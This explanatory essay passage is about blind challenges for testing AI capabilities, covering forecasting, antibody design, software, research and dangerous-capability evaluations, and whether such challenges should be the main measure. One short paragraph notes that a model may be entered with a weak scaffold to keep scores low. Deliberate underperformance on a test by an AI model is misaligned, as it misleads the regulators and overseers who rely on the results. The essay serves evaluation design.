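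Even accurate conditional forecasts may not tell a decision maker what effect a decision would have. Central banks often cut rates because the economy is already weak, so a recession could be more likely after a cut even if cuts help to prevent recessions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. The game is much simpler than an economy, but it may still show whether AI systems confuse what tends to follow a decision with what the decision causes.

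According to Alexander, both human superforecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss proves little by itself. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, although they may all come from one mistaken view of how fast AI improves. Some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI progress.

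Comparing bots with people can't reveal errors they share. If both give an event a 5% chance and it happens, both score very badly, but the gap between them is zero. Organisers should also publish absolute scores by topic, particularly if anyone will use the forecasts to make AI policy.

### Which capabilities suit the design

Few capabilities meet all four conditions for a good blind challenge: new outcomes arrive steadily, people can agree on what each outcome was, the wait for it is short, and the answer reflects the skill being tested.

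| Capability | Supply of outcomes | Objective resolution | Wait | Does the answer reflect the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting structures | Good for proteins, poor for RNA | Yes, within experimental error | Months | Yes |
| Forecasting events | Very good | Usually | Days to years | Yes, for similar questions |
| Designing antibodies | Limited by laboratory budgets | Yes, for what the laboratory measures | Weeks to months | Partly, since a drug needs other properties too |
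| Fixing software | Very good | Only if the checks accept every sound fix | Days to weeks | Mostly |
| Doing research | Poor | Often needs expert judges | Months | Poorly, if entrants only predict results |
| Dangerous capabilities | Few that are safe to publish | Depends on the substitute task | Short, with a substitute | Only as well as the substitute does |

Antibodies are a good subject for tests that create their own outcomes. *AIntibody* (Erasmus, Spector and colleagues) sets out a challenge in which entrants design antibodies on a computer and a laboratory then makes and tests them. The test is hard, because predicting how antibodies bind was a weak point in CASP's 2024 round. But entrants choose their own molecules, so the measurements cover only what they submitted. The organisers can learn whose designs worked best, but not what the best possible antibody was. A team's success is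 evidence about a particular model only if the organisers know what else the team used.

Methods for predicting the properties of existing antibodies are easier to compare, because everyone predicts the same values. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a blinded competition in autumn 2025. It covered five properties that affect whether an antibody can become a drug, such as how well it withstands heat and how much of it cells produce. Entrants could train on public measurements of 246 antibodies, and the organisers scored them on another 80. The 113 teams came from 25 countries, and different submissions won on different properties. Teams consistently scored higher when they tested their methods on held-back parts of the public data than they did on the hidden antibodies. In a field with so little data, a team's own tests can be a poor guide to how well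 its method will do on new molecules.

An AI developer may fund new experiments. Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*, run with Anthropic from 28 September to 31 October 2026, offered laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs and over $1 million in Claude credits. The organisers promised to publish every experimental result, and such data can be very useful for comparing methods. But many entrants could use Claude for free, and teams could also use specialist tools, so a high success rate would not show how much Claude contributed.

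#### Software

A blind software test could use newly reported bugs that nobody has fixed yet, with the project's own later fix as a reference. There are a great many such bugs, and the wait for a fix is often short. However, it is hard to judge whether an entry really fixes the bug, because automated checks on a new bug can be as faulty as those in SWE-bench Verified. Organisers could ask maintainers to review the entries without knowing who wrote them, though this would take a lot of skilled labour.

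Blindness is also less important for software than for forecasting, because people can run a program and see whether it works. A private set of new tasks would remove most of the risk of memorisation without making anyone wait. A blind challenge is more useful for questions that take time to answer, such as whether a repair will still be working in six months.

#### Research ability

Research produces few outcomes that organisers can score automatically. They could describe two new training methods to entrants, ask which will work better and then run both. That gives a clear answer within days, but it tests judgement about experiments more than the ability to devise and run them. Asking a system to invent a method, as Epoch AI did, tests more of the skills research requires. But each such task needs a lot of computing power and stops being blind once models have trained on the human solution.

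*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate kind of test from the UK's AI Security Institute. Coding agents had to rebuild biological AI tools from limited descriptions, with training data, a fixed amount of computing and no internet access. The institute then scored the rebuilt tools on data the agents had not seen. Two of the tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, are open source, so the agents' models had probably seen their code. The third, a molecular design tool, was closed-source, so they could not have read its code online. Agents did well on some tools but poorly on a highly complex one, and there was moderate evidence consistent with memorisation. Including a tool with unpublished code is a good idea, but if agents do worse on it, organisers still need to check whether it is just harder to build.

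#### Dangerous capabilities

Publishing the targets and answers makes a challenge easy to check, but in areas such as biological weapons or computer attacks it could help someone cause harm. Even a list of targets may reveal which steps specialists consider difficult. Muthupandiyan and colleagues warn that a published description of a tool can be enough for an AI agent to rebuild it, which could defeat attempts to restrict access to tools with harmful uses.

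Organisers can use a harmless task that needs much the same skill, or keep the answers with a trusted institute and publish only overall scores. They can still prove that they did not change the answers afterwards. Before testing starts, they add random text to the answer file, calculate a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and publish the hash. An auditor with permission to see the file can later recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The random text prevents outsiders from finding a short answer by hashing guesses until one matches.

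Secrecy doesn't help when an entrant wants a low score. A developer that would face restrictions if its model proved dangerous has little reason to enter it with a good scaffold. The testers should therefore run the model themselves and try hard to get its best performance.

### Main measure or check on faster tests

The argument for making blind challenges the main measure of AI capability is that developers can do little to influence the answers. Companies choose which benchmarks to report and may have trained on the questions, while a blind challenge gives rivals and human experts the same targets on the same day. AlphaFold2's result in 2020 convinced biologists quickly, partly because DeepMind neither set nor marked the test. Claims that AI matches human experts affect jobs, investment and regulation, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of this quality before acting on them.

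The case against relying on blind challenges is mostly practical. Developers make decisions every week and can't wait 50 days for a leaderboard, and regulators may need an answer before a model's release. Many important skills, including teaching, managing people and running long research projects, produce no outcome that organisers can score clearly. If blind challenges became the main measure, attention and money could shift towards skills that are easy to score. Small rounds also give uncertain results, so a fast test with thousands of slightly contaminated questions may sometimes rank two models more reliably than a blind test with 50 uncontaminated ones.

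The case for using blind challenges as the main measure is stronger for structure prediction and forecasting, because the challenge asks entrants to do almost exactly what users want done. For most other capabilities, blind challenges are more useful as a check on faster benchmarks. Organisers can run the same frozen systems, with the same scaffolds, on a fast benchmark and in a blind round. If a system leads by 10 points on the benchmark but has no lead in a blind round large enough to detect one of that size, the benchmark may have leaked or may measure something else. If the two results agree, organisers have reason to trust the benchmark for a while, but they should repeat the comparison when a new generation of models arrives, since those models may have been trained on the benchmark.
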